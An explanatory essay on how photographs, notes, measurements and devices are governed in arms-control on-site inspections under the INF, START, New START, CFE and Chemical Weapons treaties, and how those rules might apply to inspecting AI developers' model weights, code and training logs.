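# Photographs, notes and reports in on-site arms inspections, and what the rules would mean for AI records

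## Arms inspections and the records they produce

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to a military base, factory or laboratory, under a treaty, to check whether what a state has declared about the place is true. For example, a government first declares in writing how many missiles stand at a base and where, and inspectors then go and count them. Most of the work is routine comparison of the declaration with what is at the site.

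Satellites help check compliance with arms treaties, but they can't see through a roof, so somebody has to visit a site to check anything that stays indoors. The negotiators of the INF Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on ground-launched missiles, tried to make some missiles visible to satellites by having them moved outside. According to the text in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, either government could for up to three years ask the other to open the launcher sheds at certain bases and roll the missiles out within six hours. The missiles then had to stay in view until twelve hours after the request.

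In a short-notice inspection under that treaty, the inspecting side (the government that sent the inspectors) announced at least 16 hours ahead that a team was coming and where it would land, but not which base it wanted to see. It named the base between 4 and 24 hours after the team landed. The inspected state then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers leaving the base and nine hours to get the team there. Its escorts, the officials who accompany inspectors, told the team leader how many missiles were on the site and handed over a diagram of where they stood. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to check this. They could look inside buildings, containers and vehicles large enough to hide a missile that the treaty covered, and they could post people at the gates. They could examine missiles, and containers that the escorts said held just one missile, only from outside.

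The inspected state wants that last restriction because it has to assume that some of the visitors are intelligence officers or will talk to some when they get home. At a missile base, visitors could learn things unrelated to the number of missiles, such as how the guards work, how crews maintain the weapons and what else is parked there. At a chemical plant the worry is more commercial, since a process that took a company years to develop may be visible in the pipework. The usual remedy, which diplomats call managed access, is for the state to cover equipment or limit entry to some areas and find another way to show that it is complying. There is a limit to how much it can hide, because covering everything would not show compliance.

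### Three treaties and where they stand

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two Soviet ones for every American one on the figures declared at signing. American officers inspected Soviet sites and Soviet officers inspected American ones, including the bases in Western Europe where American missiles had stood. Each side had a quota of short-notice inspections, which started at 20 a year and fell to 15 and then 10, for a total of 185 over thirteen years. Each could also keep a permanent team of up to 30 at the gates of one plant in the other's country, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. After 1991, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine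 took the Soviet Union's place. Inspections stopped in 2001, at the end of the thirteen years, but the ban had no end date. It lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of fielding a cruise missile within the banned range, which Russia denied.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, covered longer-range weapons and took effect in February 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each side could have no more than 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The two governments exchanged data on their forces, and inspectors confirmed it on up to 18 visits a year. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner used its own technology to mark every missile and heavy bomber with a permanent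 identifier, and gave the other side the list. Inspectors could then read the identifier on a particular missile, from a position the escort chose, and see whether it matched the list.

Both governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and the inspections never restarted. Russia told the United States in August 2022 that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty while promising to stay within the limits. New START expired on 5 February 2026. In a podcast episode that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. Little seems to have come of it. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to prolong the limits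 and that Washington had declined (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. No treaty now gives American and Russian officers the right to inspect each other's nuclear forces, so the inspection rules of the INF Treaty and New START are precedents that a later agreement could copy or avoid.

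The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and has been in force since 1997. Nearly every country now belongs to it. Members may never develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague. In July 2023, members finished destroying their declared stockpiles, and most inspections now take place in the ordinary chemical industry.

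Inspectors visit ordinary companies because of how Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The same drum of chemicals may be legal in one plant and a violation in another, so an inspector has to learn something about what the company makes and how much of it, which the company would rather keep private. Of the three treaties, this one probably comes closest to the situation of an AI developer, whose products also have mostly civilian uses.

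### How information leaves a site

Some of it has gone before the inspectors land. Under the New START annex, for instance, each side gave the other scale diagrams of its facilities, with coordinates, boundaries, main roads and the structures where missiles might be. These were the inspected state's own disclosures, and it could draw them at leisure. An inspection adds several routes that are harder to control:

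- Photographs. Under the INF Treaty and the Convention the inspectors choose the shot, somebody from the inspected state takes it, and each side keeps a copy.
- Notes and measurements, such as the length of a missile stage, the weight of a container, or simply a count.
- Samples, which matter only under the Convention, since missile inspectors had nothing to put in a bottle. The plant's own people normally draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspected state may keep a portion. The analysis should happen on site where possible. If the inspectors decide that a sample has to travel, at least two laboratories that the OPCW has approved must analyse it.
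- Devices. Inspectors bring in cameras, scales and radiation detectors, and at some sites they install monitoring equipment that stays after they leave. INF escorts went through the equipment at the airport and impounded anything unconnected with the inspection. Telephones belong here too. INF inspectors could call their own embassy from the site on lines that the inspected state provided, while OPCW inspectors may contact headquarters on their own approved equipment, and in code.
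- The inspection report, the written factual account of the visit, which collects a good deal of the above in one document.
- The inspector's memory.

No one can confiscate an inspector's memories. After a day walking round a building, an inspector knows its layout, who seemed to be in charge, and which door the escorts hurried past. The inspected state can control what inspectors see, which is why the New START escort picks the spot from which an inspector reads a number. The treaty can also forbid inspectors to talk about what they saw, but that is much harder to enforce.

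At some facilities, the Technical Secretariat may also keep photographs and plans in a sealed container on site for inspectors to consult on their next visit.

### Who the inspectors work for

The INF inspection protocol forbade inspectors to disclose what they had learned without express permission from the inspecting side. An American who had been inside a Soviet missile base needed Washington's consent to talk about it, not Moscow's. The rule kept Soviet secrets out of the newspapers but not from the American government, which had sent the inspector to collect information. The Soviet Union was protected from that government by limits on what inspectors could see and carry away, and presumably also by the fact that Soviet officers were inspecting American bases on the same terms.

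OPCW inspectors, by contrast, work for an organisation to which the inspected state belongs. Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, they may not pass what they learn about a member to any state, including their own, or to any person outside the Technical Secretariat. They must work in the least intrusive way that still gets the job done, ask only for what their mandate requires, and remove as little confidential information as they can. The inspected state can have copies of any data the Secretariat gathers about its facilities. Staff see confidential material only if they need it for their work, and the OPCW sorts that material into three levels of secrecy.

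The OPCW also has a duty to the other members, who want to know whether the inspected state is cheating. If the inspectors' findings suggest a breach, the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, must inform the Executive Council, a committee of member states, without delay. If they don't, other governments learn fairly little. Where necessary, the Secretariat must make a report's contents less sensitive before sharing them with anyone but the inspected state.

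The international arrangement isn't obviously better in every case. A government that inspects its rival directly can judge the evidence itself. Under the Convention it has to trust the Secretariat's account, which it may find hard if it suspects an enemy of making nerve gas. The Secretariat also holds many countries' secrets, which makes it an attractive target for spies. For a private company, though, the international arrangement seems clearly better. Under the INF rules, the notes from inspecting a commercial laboratory would belong to a foreign government that may well have competing laboratories to protect.

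### Weights, code and logs

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI developers. If several states agreed to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, or to ban models with certain abilities, developers or their governments would declare what they had, and inspectors would visit to check, much as they did at missile bases. Most of the evidence would be in computer files, and three kinds would matter most.

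Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and training is a long, automatic process of adjusting them until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without paying for the expensive training. The weights of even a very large model can fit on a pocket-sized drive.

Source code is the instructions, written in a programming language, that prepare the data, train the model and run it. A competent engineer can read it. A developer's code contains many of the methods its competitors would like to know, and a reader can leave with the main idea of a method without copying any code.

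A training log contains the settings of a training run, the hardware the developer used, measurements of how the model was improving, and copies of the model saved during the run. It is probably the nearest thing in AI to the inventory of a missile base, since an inspector could use it to work out how much computing a run took and compare that with the declared figure. But the settings are valuable to competitors, and the saved copies contain the model's weights, so a developer that handed over a complete log would also be handing over the model.

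The missile and chemical rules rest on the assumption that a record of a thing is much less dangerous than the thing itself. Each side could safely keep a print of a missile photograph because a photograph can't be used as a weapon. But a copy of an AI model's weights is itself a working model. Source code and training logs fall somewhere between the photograph and the weights, depending on what they contain. The question is whether rules written for missiles and chemical plants would protect these records during an inspection of an AI developer, and still let inspectors prove anything about what the developer had done.

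## Who owns the camera and who takes the photograph

An inspector who wants a photograph at a missile base usually has to ask an escort to take it. The camera can belong to either side.

Each side has reasons to distrust a camera supplied by the other. The escort can't rule out that a foreign government has built something extra into the inspectors' camera, and the inspectors can't be sure that the inspected state's camera will give them a faithful picture. Whoever owns the camera, somebody has to decide whether the finished picture shows what the inspectors asked for.

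Two more treaties are useful for comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the predecessor of New START, in 1991, and it expired in December 2009. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons. Russia left it in 2023.

| Treaty | Who supplies the camera | Who takes the photograph | Who judges it |
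|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | Inspecting side | Escort | No explicit rule, but both sides see the print at once |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Inspecting side | Inspectors | Inspectors |
| START I (1991) | Inspecting side | Escort | Inspectors, through the viewfinder, before the shot |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Left open | The inspected state's or the plant's people | Inspectors, who can have it retaken |
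| New START (2010) | Inspected state | Escort | Both sides agree the angle; inspectors check focus and resolution |

### The inspectors' camera in the escort's hands

In an ordinary inspection, INF inspectors could use all the equipment they brought except the cameras. When they wanted a picture, an escort took it with the inspectors' camera, which had to produce two prints on the spot, one for each side.

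Instant film solved a problem for both governments. With ordinary film, the inspectors would have flown home with an undeveloped roll, and the inspected state could not have known what was on it. An instant print develops on site in front of everybody, so the escort knows exactly which images are leaving and the inspectors can see whether the picture is any good. There is usually no negative, so nobody can make a large enlargement later.

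The inspectors had their strongest claim to a photograph when they found an ambiguity, the treaty term for a question about an object or building that they could not settle on the spot. For example, they might find a long shape under a tarpaulin. They had to raise the question promptly with the escort, who had to offer an explanation during the inspection. If that didn't settle it, the inspected state had to photograph the object or building in the way the inspectors requested, to make clear what it was and what it was for. Any question still open at the end of the inspection went into the inspection report with the print attached.

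INF inspectors may also have had a wider right. A separate sentence in the protocol obliged the escort to photograph "the inspected facilities" at the inspectors' request and did not mention an ambiguity, so on a broad reading they could have asked for a picture of anything on the base. START I limited photographs more carefully. Under its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* (1991), the escort took two photographs of each object or building about which a question had arisen, one for each side. The escort could take both in sequence with one camera on a tripod.

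The US Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an annex to the same START I protocol, allows an inspection team two cameras with flash, an exposure meter, a lens brush, and one amber and one ultraviolet filter. American teams could bring eight packs of film and Soviet teams two. Before the escort took a picture, the inspectors could look through the viewfinder to check that the object was in the frame and in focus. The escort could first take test shots, which the inspected state kept. The escort also stood a measuring stick upright against the object at the inspectors' direction, so that anyone looking at the print could work out the object's size.

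The START I equipment list includes no camera for inspections that count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors brought tape measures, flashlights, compasses and radiation detectors. The camera was probably left out deliberately, because a close photograph of the front of a missile, where the warheads sit, could show how a state arranges them as well as how many there are.

The rules also let American engineers use two video cameras to survey the ground before the Americans built a permanent monitoring post outside a Soviet missile plant. A member of the escort operated the cameras at the engineers' request. The engineers could also bring a portable fax machine and operate it themselves with an escort present, but the inspected state could first check that anything they meant to send contained no images unconnected with the survey.

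### New START's shop-bought camera

By 2010 the inspected state, rather than the inspecting state, supplied the camera. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* requires the inspected state to provide a digital camera of at least 10 megapixels, a flash, a memory card, a tripod and a portable colour printer, and to make sure that they work. The camera and printer must be models that anyone can buy.

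The change probably has to do with how hard digital cameras are to check. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the American government's explanation of the treaty for the Senate, describes a presumption that equipment inspectors still bring themselves can't do anything unconnected with the inspection if the model is on the agreed list. The inspected state may still object that somebody has modified the item. An escort can open a film camera and look inside, but a digital camera is a small computer with storage, so it is much harder to show that nobody has tampered with it. Polaroid had also announced in 2008 that it would stop making instant film.

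When the inspected state supplies the camera, the inspectors have to worry about tampering. The rule about shop-bought models helps a little, because the inspecting side can buy the same camera and learn what it normally does. The inspected state also supplies the satellite receiver that inspectors use to confirm the position of a missile silo, and the treaty has stricter safeguards for that device. The two sides test the receivers at the airport against reference points with known coordinates, then seal them in a container until they reach the silo. The rules for the camera include no such test, presumably because the inspectors can compare the print with the object in front of them.

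The annex sets out the whole procedure:

1. The inspectors have a question about an object or building that the escort's explanation has not settled, and they ask for a photograph.
2. With the camera on its tripod, the inspectors and the escort agree on the perspective, view and angle, using the viewfinder or the screen.
3. The escort stands a measuring stick upright, directly against the object. The inspectors may record the stick's scale or length in the inspection report.
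4. The escort takes the photograph.
5. The inspectors look at a colour print and confirm that it is in focus and has enough resolution.
6. Once they have confirmed this, the escort prints two more copies for the inspection report. If the printer can't be used where the camera was, the two sides agree on another time and place.
7. Each print in the report gets a description of the object in English and Russian, and the inspection team leader and a member of the escort sign it.

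The photographed object must stand out from the background and fill at least 80 per cent of the frame's width or height. The camera must be level with the object and at right angles to its long axis. A print from an inspection must measure at least 10 by 15 centimetres. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that this small format allows teams to take a smaller printer to remote sites.

A print of the minimum size, 10 by 15 centimetres, holds about two million pixels at 300 dots per inch, which is ordinary photographic quality. The camera records at least ten million, so the print carries roughly a fifth of the detail. The inspectors receive the print, but nothing in the procedure entitles them to the image file, which is on the inspected state's memory card. An analyst in Washington or Moscow who wanted to enlarge a bolt or a label could soon reach the limit of the print's detail. It's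 hard to know whether the negotiators intended this, but an inspected state would have had good reason to welcome it.

The treaty also provides for photographs outside disputes. A state takes its own photographs when it exhibits a weapon to the other side. It might do this, for instance, to show how its nuclear-armed bombers differ from the same bombers without nuclear weapons. It must choose a perspective from which inspectors could later recognise each distinguishing feature. Missiles and bombers must be uncovered, and bombers must be photographed from the front right, at 30 to 45 degrees. These prints are larger, at least 18 by 24 centimetres. Exhibitions are planned in advance, so the printer does not have to be portable.

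### The right to send a picture back

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, OPCW inspectors don't take photographs themselves. At a commercial plant the photographer may well be an employee, who is better able than a diplomat to notice when a gauge in the background would reveal a trade secret.

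The camera could come from either side, because the text requires only that the means of making instant prints be available. Inspectors may bring any equipment the OPCW's members have approved, and the inspected state may check it on arrival and refuse anything that doesn't match its description. If the team needs equipment already on the site, the state has to help as far as it can.

The Convention is much clearer about who judges the result. The inspection team decides whether a photograph conforms to its request, and if it doesn't, the inspected state must have it retaken. The American and Russian treaties have no rule as strong. INF inspectors could see a poor print straight away, START I inspectors could look before the shot, and New START inspectors can check the print for focus and resolution. An OPCW inspector can reject even a sharp photograph if it doesn't show what the team asked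 for.

OPCW inspectors also don't need to find an ambiguity before they can ask for a picture. If an object or building does raise one, the inspected state must photograph it on request, as under the INF Treaty. If the ambiguity isn't resolved during the inspection, the inspectors must notify the Technical Secretariat at once. Their mandate, the written instructions for the inspection, limits what they can request, so a plant manager who thinks a request goes too far would have to argue that the mandate doesn't require the picture.

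Letting the inspectors decide what is in a photograph is easier to understand because the second print goes to the OPCW, which has to keep it confidential, and not to a rival government. The inspected state therefore gives away less.

### Inspectors with their own cameras

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took the opposite approach on nearly every point. Its inspectors brought their own still and video cameras, along with dictaphones, laptops, binoculars and night-vision devices, and they took the pictures themselves. They could take photographs to record the presence of the tanks, guns and aircraft that the treaty limited. They had to tell the escort beforehand whether they planned to take photographs, and the escort had to cooperate. Still cameras had to use 35-millimetre or instant film.

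The inspected state instead controlled which places could be photographed. It could declare parts of a site to be sensitive points, which nobody could photograph without the escort's approval. Photographs inside most buildings, apart from storage sites, also needed approval. The escort could cover individual pieces of equipment. When inspectors flew over the site in the inspected state's helicopter, they had to announce each time they were about to take photographs, and they still needed approval to photograph a sensitive point.

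A state that wanted to avoid photographs could have tried to declare the whole base sensitive, but two rules made this harder. Sensitive points had to be as few and as small as possible, and whenever the escort invoked one or covered an object, it had to state whether there were any treaty-limited weapons inside. If there were, it had to give their number and type and satisfy the inspectors that there were no more. Inspectors might leave without a photograph of the inside of a shed, but they would have an official statement of its contents, which could later be found to be deliberately false.

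Governments that insisted on holding the camera at a missile base let foreign officers film their tanks, probably because a tank reveals little from the outside. Armies drive them through capital cities on national holidays. There were also tens of thousands of weapons to count, and agreeing on the camera angle and printing three copies of a photograph for each doubtful one would have taken a very long time.

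### X-rays at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty made an exception to its camera rule for a much more intrusive kind of picture. The Americans kept their permanent team at Votkinsk. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, one of the missiles that the treaty banned, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency. The plant went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, and the missiles left the factory in closed canisters.

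An ordinary photograph could not show what was inside a closed canister, so the treaty let the inspecting side install equipment at the gate that could image the contents without damage. The Americans could use it on any canister that the Soviets declared to contain a missile or stage at least as large and heavy as the banned one. They could also look inside an opened canister eight times a year, with the escort present, and measure the missile's stages. They were checking that the missile was not an SS-20 and that no more than one of its stages looked like a stage of a banned missile.

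So for this one purpose the inspecting side owned the equipment, operated it and read the result. In March 1990 the Americans had their X-ray machine ready, but the two governments still disagreed about its operating procedures. The Soviet side sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, though the treaty gave the Americans that right. The Soviets were presumably worried that an X-ray of the SS-25, a modern nuclear missile they intended to keep, might show much more than the size of its stages. The two sides then agreed on procedures and the X-raying went ahead.

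The dispute shows the risk of giving inspectors control of the instrument. When the host operates a camera, the escort can see what is in the frame and can easily refuse a bad request. With an X-ray machine, the inspected state's protection depends on technical settings, such as which part of the canister the machine scans and how sharp the image is, and the state has to negotiate all of these before anyone switches the machine on.

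START I also provided for permanent posts at factory gates. The US Department of State's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists black-and-white television cameras among the American equipment for these posts. These cameras caused less difficulty in principle, because a camera fixed on a gate shows only what comes through it. The two sides could agree on the view once and leave the camera running.

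### When the frame leaves something out

All of these rules look adequate when the escort cooperates. A better test is an escort who wants the photograph to fail. For example, inspectors might find a long object beside a building, with a cover that has slipped at one end to show a metal fitting of the kind found on missile canisters. The escort says the object is a fuel tank. When the inspectors ask for a photograph, the escort frames a clear, well-lit shot that leaves out the fitting.

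Under the INF Treaty, the inspectors would have seen the problem as soon as the print developed. They could then argue that this was not the photograph they had requested, since the inspected state had to photograph the object in the way they asked, and request another. If the escort kept producing useless pictures, the doubt remained unresolved, and the question, the explanation and the pictures all went into the report. START I inspectors could have seen the problem earlier by looking through the viewfinder.

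New START inspectors have the most influence over a photograph before the escort takes it, because the rules require both sides to agree on the angle first. But the escort can refuse any angle that would show something damaging, and the annex provides no way to settle the disagreement on the spot. The check afterwards doesn't help much, because it covers only focus and resolution.

The treaty's standards could even help the escort, who could follow every rule and still hand over a picture without the detail the inspectors needed. The camera must be at right angles to the object's long axis, and a side-on view barely shows a fitting on the end. The object must also fill most of the frame, which makes it easier to measure but cuts out the surroundings, and sometimes the important detail is a crane or a set of rails a few metres away.

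If the escort breaks the rules during a New START inspection, the team leader may raise it, and the escort must prevent it from happening again. If that fails, the leader may put a statement in the inspection report, and the escort may add a reply. START I had the same arrangement. The governments can then take the matter up in the joint commission they set up to deal with such problems. Exhibition photographs may help, because if an earlier picture of the same type of weapon clearly shows a feature that is missing from the new one, the absence is easier to notice and harder to explain.

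An OPCW team in the same position would reject the photograph and have it retaken until it showed the fitting. If the plant refused, the inspectors could record the refusal in their report, which has to describe how well the state cooperated. The Director-General must ask the state for clarification if its cooperation falls short, and any remaining doubts go to the Executive Council, as a suspected breach does. Retaking the photograph would not help, however, if the plant had already covered the fitting under managed access. The inspectors would then have to press the plant to prove its account in some other way.

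Under the European treaty, the escort cannot manipulate how a photograph is framed, so a state with something to hide would have to declare the spot sensitive and then state whether the covered object was a treaty-limited weapon.

This trickery doesn't fool the inspectors, who have seen the fitting, but a photograph is meant for people who weren't there. A colonel back from a Russian base can tell colleagues in Washington what the picture left out, and they will probably believe it. Those colleagues may have more trouble convincing an ally, or anyone in Moscow. The OPCW has to persuade a council of governments, some of them friends of the accused, on the word of inspectors whom the council doesn't employ directly. It therefore needs good photographs more than the Americans or the Russians did, which is another reason for its inspectors to have the last word on whether a photograph is good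 enough.

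## Inspectors' notes, measurements and electronic devices

The camera rules don't cover drawings. If an escort keeps a metal fitting out of a photograph, the inspector can still sketch it, guess its size and take the page home. The sketch is weaker evidence than a photograph because only the inspector can vouch for it, but it may be enough for an intelligence analyst.

### A diplomat's papers

The INF Treaty gave inspectors' papers and correspondence the same "inviolability" as a diplomat's under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which meant the inspected state's officials could not seize, search or read them. START I had the same rule in its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, and New START followed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in the version on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, adds the words "including records". It also protects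 the rooms where OPCW inspectors live and work. Under the INF Treaty and START I, only the permanent teams at factory gates had protected rooms.

An inspector's notebook may contain the questions the team plans to ask the next morning, or a remark that an engineer seemed nervous near a particular shed. An inspected state that could read the notebook would know what to clean up overnight and how much the inspectors had missed.

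A state that suspects an inspector of abusing the privilege can't open the inspector's notebook. It can ask for consultations, with the other government under the INF Treaty and START I or with the OPCW's Director-General under the Convention. The Soviet Union could also have had an American who broke the inspection rules removed from the list of inspectors and sent home, but the inspector would have kept the notebook.

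Under the Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it names, and may send an observer. If the inspected state admits the observer, the observer's papers are as inviolable as an inspector's, but the observer's equipment is not.

None of this settles what inspectors may write down. The INF inspection protocol let a team bring the documents it needed but had no rule on notes. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* allows a team two rolls of adhesive tape but has no rule on notebooks. The Convention's general rules on verification have none either, and leave detailed procedures to a manual that the Technical Secretariat writes.

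### Measurements that both sides sign

INF inspectors needed measurements that nobody could dispute later, so one person from each side signed every measurement when the team took it. The signed figures went into the inspection report.

Who took the measurements depended on the site. At former missile bases, the inspected state made all the measurements at the inspectors' request, perhaps because such a base could by then house some other secret weapon. At the Votkinsk factory gate, the Americans measured the canisters with their own equipment while a Soviet escort watched and certified the result. In both cases, the two governments received the same signed number.

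New START has stricter rules on what inspectors may learn by measuring. They measure each dimension at least twice, at places the escort chooses, and average the results. A result within 3 per cent of the declared figure counts as a match, so a canister declared to be 20 metres long matches if it measures between 19.4 and 20.6 metres. The two governments have already exchanged the dimensions, so inspectors learn almost nothing new unless the declaration was wrong.

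Inspectors first measure containers and covered objects with a tape to see whether they are large enough to inspect further. The two sides agreed on the sizes in advance. At Russian bases for land-based missiles, the agreed size is 19.5 metres long and 1.95 metres in diameter, and an object has to reach at least 97 per cent of both figures. Inspectors are not allowed to look under the cover of anything shorter than about 18.9 metres, even if it looks unusual.

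### Counting neutrons

Warheads are harder to inspect, since their shape, weight and radiation could all help a foreign weapons designer. New START inspectors don't measure them. The escort may put a cover over each warhead on the front of the missile, and the inspectors count the covered shapes. The front of the missile may also carry objects that an inspector could mistake for warheads. The escort has to satisfy the inspectors that these are not nuclear, and may use a neutron detector to do it.

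Plutonium, which modern warheads contain, gives off neutrons constantly. There are also always some stray neutrons about, mostly from cosmic rays, so the detector never reads zero for long and the two sides have to agree on how much is too much. The escort takes two background readings at least 50 metres from the front of the missile, each lasting a fixed time of between 5 and 150 seconds. If B is their average, the inspectors work out a comparison number:

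comparison number = B + 4 × √B, rounded up to a whole number

With a background of 90 counts, the square root is 9.49 and four times that is 37.96. Adding this to the background and rounding gives a comparison number of 128. The escort then places the detector between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the object, facing a point the inspectors have picked, and takes two more readings. If these average 128 or less, the object is officially non-nuclear. If they average more, the inspectors record this in the report, but the annex does not require anyone to conclude that the object is a warhead.

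The formula comes from the statistics of random counts. Repeated readings of the same background scatter around their average, typically by about the square root of that average. Averaging two readings halves the variance, which is the square of that scatter. When one such average is subtracted from another, their variances add, so the difference also scatters by about √B. A harmless object would fail only if its average were four times that far above the background, which happens by chance about once in 30,000 tests. An object that added 80 counts on average to a background of 90 would almost never pass.

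An escort who wanted to cheat would look for a spot with a high background, because a higher B raises the comparison number. The annex therefore requires the escort to try another spot if the average is above 450. The escort could also swap the object, since he or she may take it off the missile out of the inspectors' sight and carry it elsewhere for the test. To guard against this, the inspectors can search the place beforehand for similar objects, then watch or seal every exit while the escort works.

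The record consists of a sketch of the object, with dimensions estimated by eye, and a few whole numbers. A detector that sorted gamma rays by energy could reveal much more, including what a nearby warhead is made of, but the annex provides only for neutron counters. INF inspectors could also use radiation detectors on closed canisters that the inspected state said held a missile not covered by the treaty.

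New START is weak here because inspectors can't insist on a detector reading. The inspected state decides whether to use the detector or to show in some other way that the object is harmless. If the inspectors are not satisfied, they can only say so.

### What gets through the airport

The counts are unreliable if someone has tampered with the detector. New START allows either side to supply the detector and the other side to examine it. If the inspectors bring their own, their government first lets the other side buy or examine a sample of each model, and the other side then has 30 days to accept or reject that model. When the detector sets arrive at the airport, the inspected state may partly dismantle them. The sets stay there in sealed containers between inspections. Each new team chooses a set and tests it. Two background readings must agree to within 30 per cent, and the detector's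 response to a small radioactive source must be within 15 per cent of its laboratory value.

For other equipment, the test at the airport under the American and Russian treaties was whether an item could do anything unconnected with the inspection. Under START I, an escort who wanted to impound an item had to give reasons, and the team leader could object. If they still disagreed, they recorded both views in a joint document, each kept a copy, and the item stayed impounded. Their governments could take up the dispute later.

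The Convention's only test is whether an item matches its approved description. The Secretariat keeps the equipment in its custody, protects it against alteration and attaches proof that it is genuine, and the inspected state may exclude an item that lacks this proof. The state may not exclude an approved instrument because of what else it might be able to do.

Modern electronics do poorly under the American and Russian test because a device such as a phone can take photographs, record speech, send messages and log its own position. New START lets inspectors have personal electronic devices in the country if the inspected state agrees, and the escort examines them on each arrival. The devices remain under the escort's control, and nobody may use them at the inspection site. A New START team therefore works with tools such as tape measures and pocket calculators. A rule like this would be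 awkward at an AI developer, because inspectors would need a computer to read most of the evidence, and a computer that can read a training log can usually copy it.

### A notebook at the gate

OPCW inspectors can bring approved computing equipment and take written notes. The Convention lets them examine any records they consider relevant. Suppose an inspector reads a chemical company's delivery records and notes how much of a controlled chemical the plant sold, which customers bought it, and that two of the dates don't match. The notes now include customers' names, which the company regards as a trade secret.

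The inspected state cannot read the notebook, because the Convention makes it inviolable. But under the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, last revised in November 2017 (OPCW, 2017), information may not leave the site without the state's consent if the state considers it confidential and has not received a copy. Anything the inspectors gathered but did not list and copy for the state is presumed irrelevant, and they must return it or destroy it under the state's supervision. The company's lawyer could therefore cite the policy to object that the notebook may not leave until the state has a copy of its contents, and the inspector could cite the Convention to reply that nobody may look inside.

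The easy solution is to copy the page. The Convention already requires the team to hand over its preliminary findings before it leaves, with copies of the written information it is taking away. If the team still maintains after full consultation that the customers' names are relevant to its mandate, the state can't object to including them in the preliminary findings. The OPCW then has the company's secret, but the company knows exactly what information the team took.

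The remark about the dates is more difficult. A copy would tell the company what the inspector has noticed, and perhaps give it time to prepare an explanation. If the company gets no copy, the Policy treats the remark as irrelevant and calls for its destruction, although it may be the most useful line in the notebook. A suspicion is arguably not information "gathered" on site, because the Policy distinguishes between information that inspectors collect and information that the Secretariat's staff generate from it, and a suspicion looks more like the second kind. But a note of a suspicion usually includes the fact that prompted it, which was gathered on site.

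Because its rule could conflict with inspectors' immunities, the Policy includes a clause requiring respect for the immunity in paragraph 11(d) of the Convention's general verification rules. Paragraph 11(d) covers samples and approved equipment, but papers come under paragraph 11(c), which the clause doesn't mention.

The Policy's suggested measures also concern objects. They include extra cleaning of equipment, changes of clothes, leaving personal articles outside an area, and sending affected equipment to the Secretariat under joint seal for decontamination. As a last resort, equipment can stay behind. The drafters evidently had in mind chemical traces on a sleeve or in a filter that a laboratory could analyse to learn about a company's process. But the list is open-ended, so a determined state could argue that it extends to notebooks.

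The inspector probably has the better legal case. The Policy is a decision that the members adopted to carry out the Convention, so it can hardly remove a protection that the Convention grants. The Convention also protects samples and equipment only "subject to provisions" elsewhere in the treaty, but puts no such condition on papers. The OPCW rules forbid measures that would impede or delay an inspection, which makes it difficult to hold a team at the gate during a dispute.

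But the inspector, like all Secretariat staff, still has to obey the Policy. In practice the team, especially its leader, would have to go through the notes, copy what is relevant and get rid of the rest. The state would have to trust them to do this honestly, since it has no right to check.

Notes typed on the Secretariat's laptop are even harder to classify, because records have stronger protection than the approved equipment they are stored on. A state might argue that the laptop should stay behind as a last resort, but it would then be holding notes that it is not allowed to read.

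Inspectors could avoid much of this by writing facts in a duplicate book, with a copy of every page for the inspected state, and their doubts in a separate one. The state might then want to see the second book.

### What inspectors remember

The Policy's definition of information includes whatever people take in through their senses or simply by being on the site, so an OPCW inspector has to keep even a remembered customer's name secret. The Policy's usual remedy for irrelevant secrets is to return or destroy them, which is impossible with a memory. An inspector who destroyed their notes at the gate could write the names out again that evening in a hotel room that the inspected state's police may not enter. That would break the rule against recording irrelevant secrets, but the state would have no way to find out.

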